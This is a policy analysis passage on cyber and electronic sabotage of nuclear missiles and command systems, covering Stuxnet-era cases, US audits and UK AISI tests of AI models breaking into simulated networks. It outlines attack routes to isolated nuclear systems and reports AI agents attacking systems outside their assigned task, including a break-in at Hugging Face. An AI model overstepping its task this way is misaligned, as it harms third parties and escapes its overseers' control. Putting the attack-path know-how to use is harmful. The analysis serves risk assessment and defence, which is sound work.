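The claim that the United States has sabotaged a nuclear state's missiles rests mainly on anonymous sources. Lewis and Unal write that President George W. Bush asked American agencies to get into the supply chain for North Korean missiles. They also mention a claim that hacking caused a failed test in 2012. That April, a North Korean rocket carrying a satellite broke up soon after launch. A rocket of the same type reached orbit in December.

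The better-known claim dates from March 2017, when David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. They noted that many of the country's missiles had then begun to fail. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, did particularly badly, failing seven of its eight tests in 2016.

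Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on North Korean missiles, replied in *Foreign Policy* the next month that ordinary engineering problems were enough to explain the failures. Most North Korean launches in those years had succeeded, and mainly new designs had failed. The Musudan's engine came from an old and demanding Soviet design for submarine missiles. North Korea had not flown the missile before 2016, and it sometimes launched another within days or weeks of a failure, which left little time to find the cause.

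The test record alone can't settle the dispute. If a missile like the Musudan normally fails half the time, the chance of seven or more failures in eight tests is only 3.5 per cent, which would look suspicious. If it normally fails three-quarters of the time, the chance is 37 per cent. Outsiders do not know the normal rate, and the calculation treats the tests as independent, although one unrepaired fault could have caused several of the failures. Sabotaged parts and badly made parts would leave similar wreckage.

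The engineering explanation seems more likely to account for most of the failures, because it also explains why older missiles kept working. It doesn't rule out some sabotage, but any sabotage had little lasting effect. North Korea switched to missiles with a different engine and in 2017 tested two types with intercontinental range.

Uncertainty about the cause of the failures might still have helped the United States. As in the models of hidden sabotage, a government that blames its own engineers may abandon a design that would have worked without the sabotage. But North Korean engineers could learn from each failure and try again, which they could not do during a nuclear war.

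### The accusation about China's clock

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, of a three-year campaign to break into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps China's official time, and state media say that military systems, communications, finance and the electricity supply depend on it. The NSA declined to comment. The accusation is plausible, since intelligence agencies try to enter networks of this sort, but it comes from a rival intelligence service.

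Two months after the ministry's accusation, *The Washington Times* suggested a connection to missile defence, reporting that defence analysts saw the accusation as a clue to the secret left-of-launch programme. The accusation itself does not establish this connection. Chinese missiles use the BeiDou satellite navigation system, which depends on the centre for accurate time. The newspaper wrote that intruders could "theoretically" have planted software to give missiles false positions, and suggested that AI could help redirect Chinese missiles towards Beijing.

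This last suggestion goes far beyond the evidence. Long-range nuclear missiles generally steer by inertial guidance, which uses onboard instruments to measure the missile's movement and needs no outside signal. False time could make weapons that rely on satellites less accurate and disrupt communications networks that need synchronised clocks, but neither effect would necessarily stop a nuclear launch.

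The intrusion, if it happened, could have a simpler explanation. The centre serves so many networks that the NSA could have wanted access for ordinary espionage or for use in a conventional war. Chinese officials could mistake either for preparation for an attack on nuclear forces, and an American newspaper has now suggested that this was the purpose.

### Links cut in wartime

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is much better documented. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT internet service and sent commands that wiped the memory of customers' modems. The satellite was undamaged, but Viasat said that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost remote monitoring. Viasat stabilised its network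 within days, but many modems were unusable, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

The Ukrainian armed forces were among the customers. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described "a really huge loss in communications", but later said the military had used the service mainly as a backup. Ukraine kept control of its forces. Commanders had other links, and SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service began to arrive within days.

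The Viasat attack is in some ways more relevant than Stuxnet to an attacker interested in NC3. The attackers cut communications instead of damaging machinery, at a time they chose. They disabled thousands of separate modems through one entry point into the management network, which is a clear example of common-mode failure. But KA-SAT, the network they attacked, was a commercial service connected to the internet, and the other communications links still worked.

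Ukraine later came to depend heavily on Starlink. On 24 July 2025 the service failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed its own internal software, so the outage was an accident, not an attack. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said Starlink was down along the entire front and units had to fly missions without video. An interruption of that length could be decisive for missile silos under nuclear attack, but is unlikely to be decisive for submarines.

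Physical attacks have also been used against missiles before launch. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian mobile launchers and, according to an Israeli think tank, killed or otherwise put out of action key missile technicians. Israeli aircraft met little opposition over Iran, yet Iran still fired hundreds of ballistic missiles during the 12-day war. It would probably have fired considerably more without the strikes.

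### Objections to hacking missiles

Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, objected to left of launch soon after McKeon's testimony. An interceptor is used after the enemy fires, but a cyber attack would probably have to happen before then, and it would depend on having already broken into the enemy's networks, perhaps in peacetime. Futter therefore thinks the United States could no longer easily describe its missile defence as purely defensive.

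Futter also thinks that China and Russia would be alarmed even if the United States aimed only at North Korea. They can see that the United States has too few interceptors to stop a large attack, but they have no way to count its exploits. He expected Russia to keep its forces on high alert, and China to enlarge its arsenal and reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has since built fields of silos for more than 350 intercontinental missiles, which fits part of his forecast. But the silos are weak evidence that fear of cyber attack drove the expansion, because Futter noted at the time that Chinese planners already feared American precision weapons and interceptors.

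Lewis and Unal worry more about mistakes in a crisis. A government that has planted code in a rival's missiles may wrongly trust it to work, and in the bargaining example such false confidence is enough to make an attacker stand firm. If the government is bluffing, the rival may call the bluff. The rival may also decide to use its missiles before it loses them. Lewis and Unal think this could happen whether or not the sabotage is real, because believing in it is enough to reduce confidence in the missiles. North Korea has since made such a crisis more dangerous with a 2022 law that provides for nuclear use if an attack endangers its command system.

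Futter, like Lewis and Unal, warned that the United States could suffer from the methods it develops, because other countries may copy them and American missiles also depend on software. Futter doubted that the United States would keep its advantage in cyber attack. He proposed talks on a moratorium on hacking nuclear forces, but admitted that a moratorium would be hard to verify.

Advocates reply that the 2019 review restricted pre-launch attacks to regional conflicts or conflicts with rogue states. Good Authority, a political science website, objected that a regional war could involve Russia or China, and that one country's pre-emptive defence can look like a first strike to another. The 2025 executive order further weakens the advocates' reply because it sets no such restriction.

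David Trachtenberg, a Pentagon official who defended the 2019 review, argued in CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review* that other countries already integrate their offensive weapons, so the United States should also integrate interceptors, protection and attacks on missiles. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to want the capability, but it leaves out how a nuclear rival would react.

Even people who favour left-of-launch operations are cautious about relying on them. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that the best time to defeat a missile is before launch, but that electronic disruption may stop working as the enemy adapts. Patrycja Bazylczyk of CSIS says such efforts "are not alternatives to active missile defenses" and work alongside them. A president who also had interceptors would have less need to rely entirely on an exploit. But China fears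 this combination most, because sabotage that stopped most of a small nuclear force could leave few enough missiles for the interceptors to handle.

The argument that a leader would use his missiles before losing them is less convincing when the threat is sabotage instead of bombing. A leader who suspects that his missiles will fail has less reason to start a nuclear war with them, and he could also negotiate or disperse them, as Kroenig and Massa point out. He might still put his forces on alert or give local commanders more authority to fire, which would make an accident more likely.

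### From weaker states to a major nuclear power

The operations against Iran and possibly North Korea had modest aims, since the attacker could count a delay as a success and try again after a failure. A state trying to disarm a major nuclear power would need nearly complete success on the first attempt. Russia has about 330 intercontinental missiles and 192 submarine-launched ones, according to a 2025 estimate cited by the Atlantic Council. If sabotage stopped 90 per cent of them, about 52 would remain, slightly more than North Korea's whole projected force in 2035. The present American system could engage 11 of those if it fired four interceptors at each, and many of the missiles carry several warheads.

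The attacker would also know less about whether its sabotage had worked. International inspectors published counts of the centrifuges at Natanz, and American satellites and radars could detect North Korean missile failures. Russia and China test their missiles too, but an exploit would have to stay inactive during those tests to avoid discovery, so the attacker would learn whether it worked only when the rival tried to retaliate.

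The Viasat attack suggests that an attacker could stop many weapons by disabling the communication links they share, without having to disable each weapon separately. A major power's nuclear forces would still be harder to disrupt than a commercial internet service, because the attacker would have to disable several kinds of link at once.

The public record probably misses some operations. Successful sabotage may stay secret for decades, or the victim may never notice it. Officials who leak stories to journalists may also exaggerate what they achieved. The lack of a nuclear response to the reported operations is poor evidence that such operations are safe. Iran and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and if the United States did sabotage North Korean tests, North Korea may not have known. There is no public case of a country with hundreds of missiles discovering an attack on its nuclear forces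 during a war.

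## Audits and failures of nuclear command systems

Most accounts of attacks on other countries' missiles come from outsiders. Reviewers with security clearances have examined the American command system, but they publish only part of what they find. Their published reports describe many weaknesses in the Pentagon's computers generally, but include much less about whether anyone could use those weaknesses to stop a nuclear order.

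### The Defense Science Board's warning

For *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers to the Pentagon spent 18 months studying computing across the military, including its nuclear forces, and heard more than 50 briefings. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent that combined hacking with its other military and intelligence resources.

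The board sorted attackers into six tiers. The lowest two use known flaws, and the middle two can find new ones. The top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. Only a few countries could do this, including the United States, China and Russia.

The military regularly checked that its nuclear forces were reliable and ready, but nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against a top-tier cyber attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. The board was therefore reporting that tests were missing, and it did not report a known way to block a launch.

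Its most alarming evidence came from the Pentagon's "red teams", which play the enemy in exercises. Using tools that anyone could download, they typically caused so much disruption that the exercise had to start again without the cyber attack. But these were general military exercises, so they are weak evidence about nuclear equipment with no internet connection.

The board also warned that a test can reveal a weakness but can never prove that a system is secure. For example, a flaw with a 2 per cent chance of showing up in any one exercise would have a 36 per cent chance of going unnoticed in 50 exercises in a row.

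The board wanted Strategic Command to make sure NC3 and the weapons would still work after a top-tier attack. It expected nuclear deterrence to hold until then, because the few states capable of such an attack had a lot to lose and the United States could probably identify the attacker. AI that finds new flaws cheaply would help more countries reach the middle tiers. It would help them less in reaching the top tiers, which may also require spies and access to suppliers.

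### Later reviews

In 2017 the board called for the "immediate establishment" of a programme to certify nuclear forces and NC3 against cyber attack (quoted in Borja, 2019, *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*). The programme was to cover suppliers, insiders and physical sabotage as well as remote hacking. The gap the board had found in 2013 had evidently not been fully closed.

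The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2018 that cyber testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and worked largely undetected, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The GAO did not name the systems. According to Borja, GAO staff confirmed that the study included nuclear weapon systems, but outsiders can't tell whether the testers took over any of those.

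Another GAO review examined six of the largest of the Air Force's 62 NC3 systems and found that the service understood their short-term upkeep needs better than their long-term ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command*. A separate GAO review looked at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The agency was still trying to list the systems with possible cyber flaws, even though it was putting more digital equipment into weapons and factories, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*.

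Electronic attack gets less attention in these reviews. One exception is a Defense Science Board study of the systems the president uses to command in a national crisis. Inside Defense reported that the study expressed "deep concerns" about both electronic warfare and cyber attack.

The newest reviews come from the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog:

- The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) asked whether command would survive a nuclear attack. The report is classified and there is no redacted version.
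- The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), announced in January, is to assess how well the Pentagon is reducing cyber risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. No findings appear to be public yet.
- The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force Defense Critical* (2026), issued in May, assessed the Air Force's progress in fixing flaws that earlier assessments had found in its critical infrastructure.

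In 2013 the board said publicly that needed tests had not been done. The Pentagon has since carried out more of them but keeps the most relevant results secret. A foreign intelligence service might know more about these results than the American public does.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

The best-documented failure in American nuclear communications was an accident. At about 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, launch officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles. These were a third of the base's missiles and one-ninth of the country's intercontinental missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site*.

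About ten hours earlier, a maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card in a launch computer. The card then slipped a sixteenth of an inch out of place, either from vibration or because the worker had not inserted it properly. This account comes from Air Force documents described in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*. Launch centres take turns communicating with the missiles, and the faulty one began transmitting in the wrong time slot, according to an Air Force spokesman cited in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Crews isolated the problem and restored contact after about 45 minutes. Security teams spent several hours inspecting all 50 silos and found no sign of sabotage.

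The Associated Press (2010) reported that the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Backup systems were working, and an airborne launch centre could have taken over from the crews on the ground if the president had ordered a launch. The country's other 400 intercontinental missiles, its submarines and its bombers were unaffected.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the loss of contact with 50 missiles through one circuit board "a very serious reliability issue". He said he had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts. Pessin (2010) reports in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. During the 2010 failure, officers did not know whether it was an accident, and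 they could not have stopped an unauthorised launch.

The 2010 outage also suggests a weakness in the voting rule that helps protect silo missiles. Under that rule, an attacker has to silence four of the five crews in a squadron, but one faulty centre seems to have cut off the whole squadron in 2010 because all five centres share a network. An attacker who could reproduce the fault might need to get into only nine centres, one per squadron, instead of 36 to cut off all 450 missiles.

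An attacker would still have to deal with the aircraft. But if Russian missiles were on their way, an aircraft would have to be within range of the silos in less than 30 minutes, and the 2010 outage lasted longer than that. An attacker already launching a nuclear strike could therefore gain a good deal from such a failure.

### What the investigators found

President Obama ordered an investigation into whether a hacker could get into the arsenal and launch a missile. The resulting 88-page report, called Red Domino, was finished in December 2011 and is classified.

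Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist and former launch officer, later wrote that investigators had found internet connections at the Minuteman silos. He said hackers could have used them to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks (*Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017, originally in the *New York Times*). But Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote Red Domino, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". VICE News describes the existing system as completely air-gapped.

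Morris knew the report at first hand, while Blair relied on officials involved in the investigation. Blair's claim is more specific, though, and the two accounts could be compatible if the investigators found a connection and considered it minor. The flaw Blair describes would be more useful than the 2010 fault for blocking retaliation. It would last long enough to matter even if no nuclear strike followed immediately, and the airborne launch centre could not get around it because the missiles themselves would not work.

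Blair also described a firewall flaw discovered in the mid-1990s, in a passage quoted by the American political blog Hot Air in *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017). The flaw could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by requiring crews to confirm any unexpected launch order with a second source before accepting it. This protects against forged orders, but an attacker might stop a genuine one by blocking the confirmation.

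### Replacing old equipment

The United States is replacing nearly all of its nuclear systems, most of which date from the Cold War. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in April 2025 that modernising command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years, out of $946 billion for all nuclear forces.

Plans to replace the command aircraft are further along for some missions than for others. In 2024, the Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract to replace the aircraft that would carry national leaders in a nuclear war. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $1.2 billion for new aircraft to relay orders to submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The planes that now relay those orders also serve as the airborne command post and can remotely launch missiles in silos. Their replacements will do only the submarine mission, and in 2025 the Pentagon was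 still studying what to do about the command post. The backup that officials pointed to in 2010 is therefore one of the less settled parts of the plan. The existing planes are supposed to keep flying until 2038.

The Air Force is restructuring the Sentinel missile programme, which is meant to replace Minuteman, after a large cost overrun. The programme still has serious schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress*. Delays will keep the old missiles and their launch equipment in service for longer.

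Old equipment is harder to hack in some ways, because it has few connections and runs on hardware that not many people understand. But in 2016 the GAO found that one command system, which still used eight-inch floppy disks, cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because spare parts were obsolete. The Air Force has since replaced the disks. The lack of parts also limits how long a country can keep old equipment, however secure it is.

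Engineers can monitor digital equipment for intruders, encrypt its traffic and repair flaws with software updates, but they also have to trust more code and more suppliers. Acton told VICE News that it was "simply impossible to protect networked devices from cyber threats" and that he did not see what nuclear forces would gain from networking. The Defense Science Board's 2017 report also advised that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. The Pentagon could accept much of this advice and still replace its old computers, because a digital system does not have to be connected to everything else.

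Updates are also harder to install on missiles than on office computers. Borja says maintenance can leave fewer missiles available for their targets, so the Air Force plans it weeks or months ahead. Requests to reassign targets usually go in about 45 days before the change. If updates to Sentinel needed similar notice, a flaw that AI found in a day could stay unpatched for more than a month after defenders learned of it.

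Some flaws are almost impossible to remove once equipment is in use. Borja cites Spectre, a design flaw in computer processors that became public in 2018. Manufacturers could not replace the chips because every chip then on sale had the same flaw, and software fixes were incomplete. She therefore wants engineers to build in security while they are still designing the new missiles.

Hays warns that connecting old systems to newer digital ones during the changeover creates weak points where they meet. He also thinks too many organisations share responsibility for NC3, which makes it harder to ensure that all the parts fit together. The replacement programmes will take many years, so the mixed system could last for decades, and by then some of the new equipment will be old. For example, Britain installed a version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing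 security updates for it six years later. The submarines reportedly have special safeguards.

### Where an isolated system meets the outside

The worker who fitted the circuit card in 2010 legitimately bypassed the air gap by working on the equipment in person. A malicious technician could do the same, or a tampered part could be installed during such work.

The supply chain is harder to guard because an attacker can tamper with a part long before it arrives. The Defense Science Board reported that counterfeit parts from commercial suppliers had become widespread in military systems, and that many systems used the same foreign-made processors, so the same flaw could make many of them fail at once.

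Old hardware can also be compromised. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence bugged 16 electric typewriters at American diplomatic missions in Moscow and Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it. The operation required physical access to the machines but no skill at finding flaws in code, so a lead in AI would not have done much to replace that access.

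Malware can reach an isolated network when someone loads software or data onto it. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified American military networks, and Stuxnet crossed an air gap in a similar way. Neither case involved NC3, but someone has to load new software and targeting data into nuclear systems too. An insider could introduce malware deliberately in the process, or an honest employee could do so by mistake.

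Radio and satellite links are the only outside contact that NC3 cannot do without, because orders have to reach the weapons. VICE News lists the radio receivers on Minuteman missiles among the possible entry points that the Air Force could not immediately rule out in 2010. Forging a launch order would also require valid codes, and according to Borja, the president's code reportedly exists only in physical form, so hackers could not copy it from a computer. However, codes do not prevent jamming or protect the ground stations that process satellite warnings. Hays says these stations are becoming more complex and connecting more networks.

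### Other countries' systems

No comparable audits are public for Russia, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. Most of what outsiders know about Russian command comes from retired officers, such as those who described Perimeter. Even less is known about Chinese command, and public information on the other three countries consists of little more than official statements about who holds authority.

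The Defense Science Board thought that America's opponents had "many of the same risks" in their own systems. This is plausible for general problems such as dishonest suppliers and careless staff. But a specific American flaw may not exist elsewhere, because other countries use different equipment and procedures. North Korea's command network is probably much smaller than the American one, which would leave less software to attack but also fewer backup routes if an attack succeeded. India and Pakistan have reportedly kept many of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so an attacker might try to delay the order to assemble them, a step that American silo missiles do not need.

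Published audits can also make the United States look more vulnerable than countries that publish nothing. A rival that publishes nothing might have worse security, or it might have a simple system that works well. An AI leader hoping to block retaliation would need to find out which by spying on that particular rival.

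## Measurements of AI cyber capability

The public evidence comes from simulations of other networks, because nobody outside government can test an AI model against a real nuclear command system. The most useful tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI models try to break into them. AISI gives successive models the same tasks, so progress is fairly easy to see.

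### A 32-step attack

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The network contains deliberate flaws and has almost no defences. Nobody monitors it for intruders, no software blocks them, and the model is not penalised for setting off alerts.

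In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

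With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions roughly a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six could partly be luck. It also needn't reflect a large change in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time would finish 60 per cent. In a long attack, a small gain in reliability or a small extra obstacle at each step therefore greatly changes the chance of finishing.

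### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and centrifuges, resemble missile launch equipment more than office networks do. Both do one specialised job, control physical machinery and often stay in service for decades. Stuxnet attacked an industrial control system.

AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on industrial equipment, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

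This is the most relevant public result for NC3, but it is weak evidence. The range had no active defenders. A model may also have learned from the manuals that manufacturers publish for commercial industrial controllers, while launch computers for nuclear missiles have no public manuals.

### A network without planted flaws

The newest test, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic, and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The models had to take control of the research section without hints.

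AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

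The models also formed theories about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built their own tools, as Help Net Security's *AI crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. This approach matters for NC3 because an attacker there would face unfamiliar equipment and could not rely on known techniques.

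Several things made the test easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. One of the Windows security features was off, no human defenders were present, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A government using AI against a nuclear rival would presumably disable those safeguards too, so that last condition seems fair. The lack of defenders matters more, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

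The router mistake weakens the test, but engineers working on a nuclear network could make a similar one. Experts spent months designing the test network to be secure and still left an error that the models found and used.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing power or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

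### How fast the models are improving

AISI also sets short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It uses them to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is measured by how long an expert takes, not how long the model takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes.

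In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

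These estimates have become hard to update because the tasks are too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, so for the rest it relied on experts' guesses about how long a human would need.

Extending the trend to an operation like Stuxnet would be a mistake. At 4.7 months per doubling, if models could do 12-hour tasks today, they could do tasks lasting a working year, about 2,000 hours, in roughly three years. But part of Stuxnet's difficulty was getting code into an isolated plant, and recruiting an engineer to carry it in does not get faster at the same rate as finding software flaws.

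### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Three weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had said only that it could not rule out Critical. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

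OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out the two levels. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
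- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework lists "hacking military or industrial systems" among the possible results, but the rating is for general skill, and OpenAI has not claimed that Astra can get into any military system.

OpenAI's evidence concerns widely used software. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file gave it control of the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. In a separate evaluation for OpenAI, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

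The browser result is impressive because security researchers have spent decades searching browsers for flaws. Military equipment often contains commercial processors and software, so some of this skill would carry over. But anyone can download a browser and attack it as often as they like. OpenAI's summary says Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", and access would be the hardest thing for an attacker on NC3 to get.

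OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own product against it, so the rating warrants some caution. AISI's results three months later make the rating more believable, because in Zero Energy the models had to find their own way through a fairly well-protected network, given only a goal.

An attacker would also need a model that stays within its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that was not their target. OpenAI later set up decoys to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. If a government sent an agent like Sol to spy on a rival's conventional forces, the agent might also enter a nuclear network, which is the kind of accident Acton fears.

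### How long the lead lasts

A state's lead in AI is worth less if its rivals can soon download an equally good model. Anyone can copy open-weight models and run them on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

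The lower figure comes from short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports an AISI estimate that open-weight models may gain abilities like those in the Zero Energy test in 2027.

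The gap between two governments could be larger or smaller than this. The AI leader's intelligence agencies might use models that no company has released, and run many more copies. The laggard might have secret models of its own, or steal the leader's. Open-weight models limit how far the laggard can fall behind, if developers keep publishing them and the laggard has enough computers to run them.

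A few months can also make a large difference on a particular target. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the Astra models succeeded every time. If a nuclear network were about as difficult to attack, a single new model could make a previously safe lagging state vulnerable.

For a lead in AI to matter against NC3, the leading state has to find a flaw, get an exploit into place and still have it working when a crisis comes. AI could shorten the search for a flaw to days, but getting the exploit into place took Stuxnet's creators years. If the leading state started from nothing, its rival might have an equally good model before the exploit was in place.

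A lagging state remains vulnerable after it catches up, until it finds and repairs the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gets a comparable model seven months after the leader finds the flaw, needs two months to search its own systems, and takes another 15 to test and install the repair. The flaw then remains for 24 months. If the leader needs 12 of those months to get the exploit into place, it has a working exploit for the other 12.

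Nuclear crises are rare, so the leader might never get to use it unless willing to start a crisis itself. If crises began at random about once a decade, the chance of one starting during those 12 months would be around 10 per cent.

### Repairing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI did this with its own cloud computers. OpenAI plans to give defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after a small group of testers has tried them.

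A nuclear state has a considerable advantage in finding flaws in its own systems, because it has the source code, the designs and spare equipment to experiment on. An attacker may have to steal all three. The defender might therefore find a flaw with a weaker model than the attacker would need. AISI points out that users can host open-weight models privately, so a state that lags in AI could run one on an isolated computer inside a military laboratory, without sending secret code to a foreign company.

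This advantage is smaller if the government doesn't fully control its code. Some of it may be decades old, with missing documentation, and some may belong to suppliers who never handed over the source code. A defender also has to repair every flaw that could stop a launch order, while the attacker might need only one that affects many systems.

Engineers can remove whole classes of flaws by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers verified in 2009. The proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. In a later Pentagon research programme, engineers used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave hackers control of one part of its computer, but the hackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

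Formal verification suits launch equipment better than most software, because the equipment does few things and rarely changes. AI could make it cheaper by writing the proofs, which a computer can then check. But a proof does not protect against a wrong specification, a flaw in the processor, a technician installing a tampered part, or jamming.

Nuclear forces are at the greatest disadvantage in repairing flaws. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A missile force that plans maintenance weeks ahead cannot deal with flaws that quickly. Much old nuclear equipment already has no outside connection, and a government cannot take it out of service until a replacement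 exists.

There is no public data comparing how fast nuclear states repair classified systems. The AI leader's engineers would probably get the best models first, but they might still be slower than engineers in a state with weaker AI if they had to test more types of equipment or follow stricter rules for certifying changes. A small country with one kind of launcher could perhaps replace its software in a few weeks, but if it rushed, it might install a new fault or a supplier's malicious code.

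Rarely updated equipment also poses a problem for the attacker, because it offers few chances to insert malicious code. Once inserted, though, the code may remain for years.

### Gaps in the public tests

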